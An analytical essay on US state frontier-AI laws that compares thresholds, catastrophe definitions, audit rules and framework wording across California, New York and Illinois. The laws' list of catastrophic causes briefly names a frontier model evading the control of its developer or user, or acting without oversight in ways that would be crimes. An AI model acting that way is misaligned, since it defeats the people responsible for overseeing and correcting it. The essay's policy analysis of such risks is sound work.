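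Their main example of a proxy going wrong was the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from using extra compute when the model answers questions. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not for answering questions.

One solution the paper suggested is to set several thresholds and apply the law to any model that meets at least one, such as a level of general ability or a score on a biology test. A developer would then have to stay below every threshold to avoid the law, whereas under SB 53 it can avoid the main duties by staying below one. But more thresholds would cover more harmless models, so the paper discussed letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. SB 53 also lacks a releasing clause of this kind.

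### A closed list of catastrophes

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework for "catastrophic risk", which it defines with both numbers and causes. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

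- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The list has no catch-all clause. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant follow a model's mistaken advice and cause a leak that injures 200 people. The harm is four times the threshold, but SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk because nobody built a weapon, the model did nothing criminal, and people were in control throughout. The law might also exclude a $2 billion cyberattack in which criminals used a model but closely supervised each step.

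The law also excludes some harms, such as those from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so if copies of a financial model all sold shares at once, as in the earlier example, the crash could wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars without meeting the definition.

### The broader wording in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a more open definition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut their models down (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

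According to Inside Global Tech, critical harms meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or unsupervised acts by an AI that would be crimes if a person did them. The list ended with a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. An earlier version used similar wording, "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

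This clause could have extended the harms covered, but not the models. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that only another law could change that. From 2027, an agency could have adjusted the separate compute threshold for models in general, but it could not have singled out a particular model.

The clause would probably have covered the chemical leak, because 200 serious injuries are comparable to other mass-casualty events. The main argument for such a clause is that drafters cannot list every way a new technology might hurt people. The clause would have been harder to apply to scams that cost thousands of victims a combined $600 million. That sum exceeds the bill's damage threshold, but people could disagree about whether fraud on that scale threatens public safety and security.

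Commenters on Zvi's guide disagreed about how courts would read "other grave harms" in SB 1047. One argued that the phrase could easily stretch to situations the bill's supporters had not intended, and expected judges to interpret it in whatever way was politically convenient. Another was confident that courts would follow the text, and thought a governor who wanted sweeping powers would be more likely to declare an emergency than to use the bill.

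The second commenter has the better argument about the courts. "Comparable severity" ties the catch-all to the listed harms, and American judges often read general words at the end of a list as limited to things like those before them. The objection is stronger for developers, who would have had to decide before release which unlisted harms to guard against. A later amendment reduced their legal risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that the attorney general could have sued only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Courts would then have judged a particular event rather than a company's predictions, but too late to prevent much of the damage.

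The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". California removed the clause covering an open-ended category of harm, even though misreading it would arguably have had less serious consequences for developers under SB 53. That law mainly requires developers to describe how they manage risks, and does not make them liable for failing to take reasonable care.

### New York and Illinois

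New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53. LegiPlex (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The amended law has the same thresholds and closed list of catastrophes as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

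Illinois used them too. Its SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
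| Thresholds for the main duties | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Can an official add a developer below them? | No | No | No |
| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2029 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
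| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York's law lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to carry out the law. The office may also consider extra reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. This is a limited extending clause, because the office can use it to add duties for developers the law already covers but not to lower the compute threshold.

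New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that laws can fail when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, citing earlier AI policy in New York. A public list helps a little, since competitors and journalists can ask why a well-known developer is missing, but they may not know how much compute that developer used.

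Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the mandatory audit Illinois's most significant departure from the other two laws. In California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and report any material deviations from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

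This gives Illinois a regular check on whether companies keep their promises, but not whether the promises are good enough. A developer that follows a weak framework could get a clean report every year.

### Why vague promises are safer to publish

A company's framework might promise to test its models every three months. It might also promise to look for new kinds of risk and update its approach "as appropriate". If the company tests a month late, the attorney general can prove a breach from the dates. To prove a breach of the second promise, the attorney general would have to show that an update was appropriate and that the company failed to make it. The company would usually win that argument, because it wrote the word "appropriate" and has most of the evidence.

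A precise framework can also produce violations that have little to do with safety. If a company makes 20 dated commitments a year and has a 5 percent chance of missing each, it has a 64 percent chance of missing at least one. In 2024, Anthropic admitted to completing a round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a similar delay could count as a violation. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no good-faith exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general could still decide not to sue, and any penalty would depend on how serious the violation was.

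The fines alone are a weak reason to rewrite a framework, because a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might reveal internal documents, so company lawyers are likely to prefer wording that is hard to breach.

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework also lets it use the exceptions it wrote there, which makes releasing clauses more useful to companies. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under its clause on less careful competitors, and met the clause's conditions, it would still be following its framework.

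All three laws let a developer change a promise it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. SB 53 would not have prevented that change, but it would have required Anthropic to explain it publicly.

The laws limit how vague a framework can be. It must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it responds to incidents, among other topics. New York requires the framework to do this "in detail", which may prove stricter than California's wording. A developer also can't make materially misleading statements about its risk management, so it would risk breaking the law by publicly presenting a loose promise as a firm one.

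In an Illinois audit, the auditor can easily check whether a test took place on time, but may only be able to confirm that somebody considered whether an update was "appropriate". Auditors may therefore ask for clearer commitments, while companies that want clean reports may prefer vague ones. A likely compromise is a framework that, like the EU Code, sets out procedures precisely but leaves the result open.

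California has no comparable check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These sources are more likely to reveal a missed deadline than a poor judgment about what was appropriate.

### Company texts since SB 53 took effect

The Midas Project's February 2026 allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how ambiguity can protect a company. OpenAI called the wording of its own framework ambiguous and relied on the narrower reading. To win a case under SB 53, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the framework required the disputed safeguard.

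Changes to companies' frameworks are mixed evidence that legal penalties discourage firm promises. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general pledge to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because Anthropic gave other reasons and Google had already loosened some of its wording in September 2025, before the law was in force.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is evidence of the opposite, because legal duties seem to have led the company to write down more than before. But its risk tiers for harmful manipulation probably reflect the EU Code more than SB 53, which does not list manipulation among the causes of catastrophic risk.

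Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and courts may need to decide which documents count as that framework. A company could argue that only the compliance document counts and that its better-known safety policy is voluntary. It could also argue that the framework excludes promises about risks outside the legal definition of catastrophe. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to those promises, but the attorney general would have to prove that the company had misled people, not just that it had broken a promise.

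SB 53 exempts safety employees' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of those reports, but only in anonymous and combined form. Outsiders may therefore learn that employees have accused developers of breaking their frameworks, but not which developers or which promises were involved.
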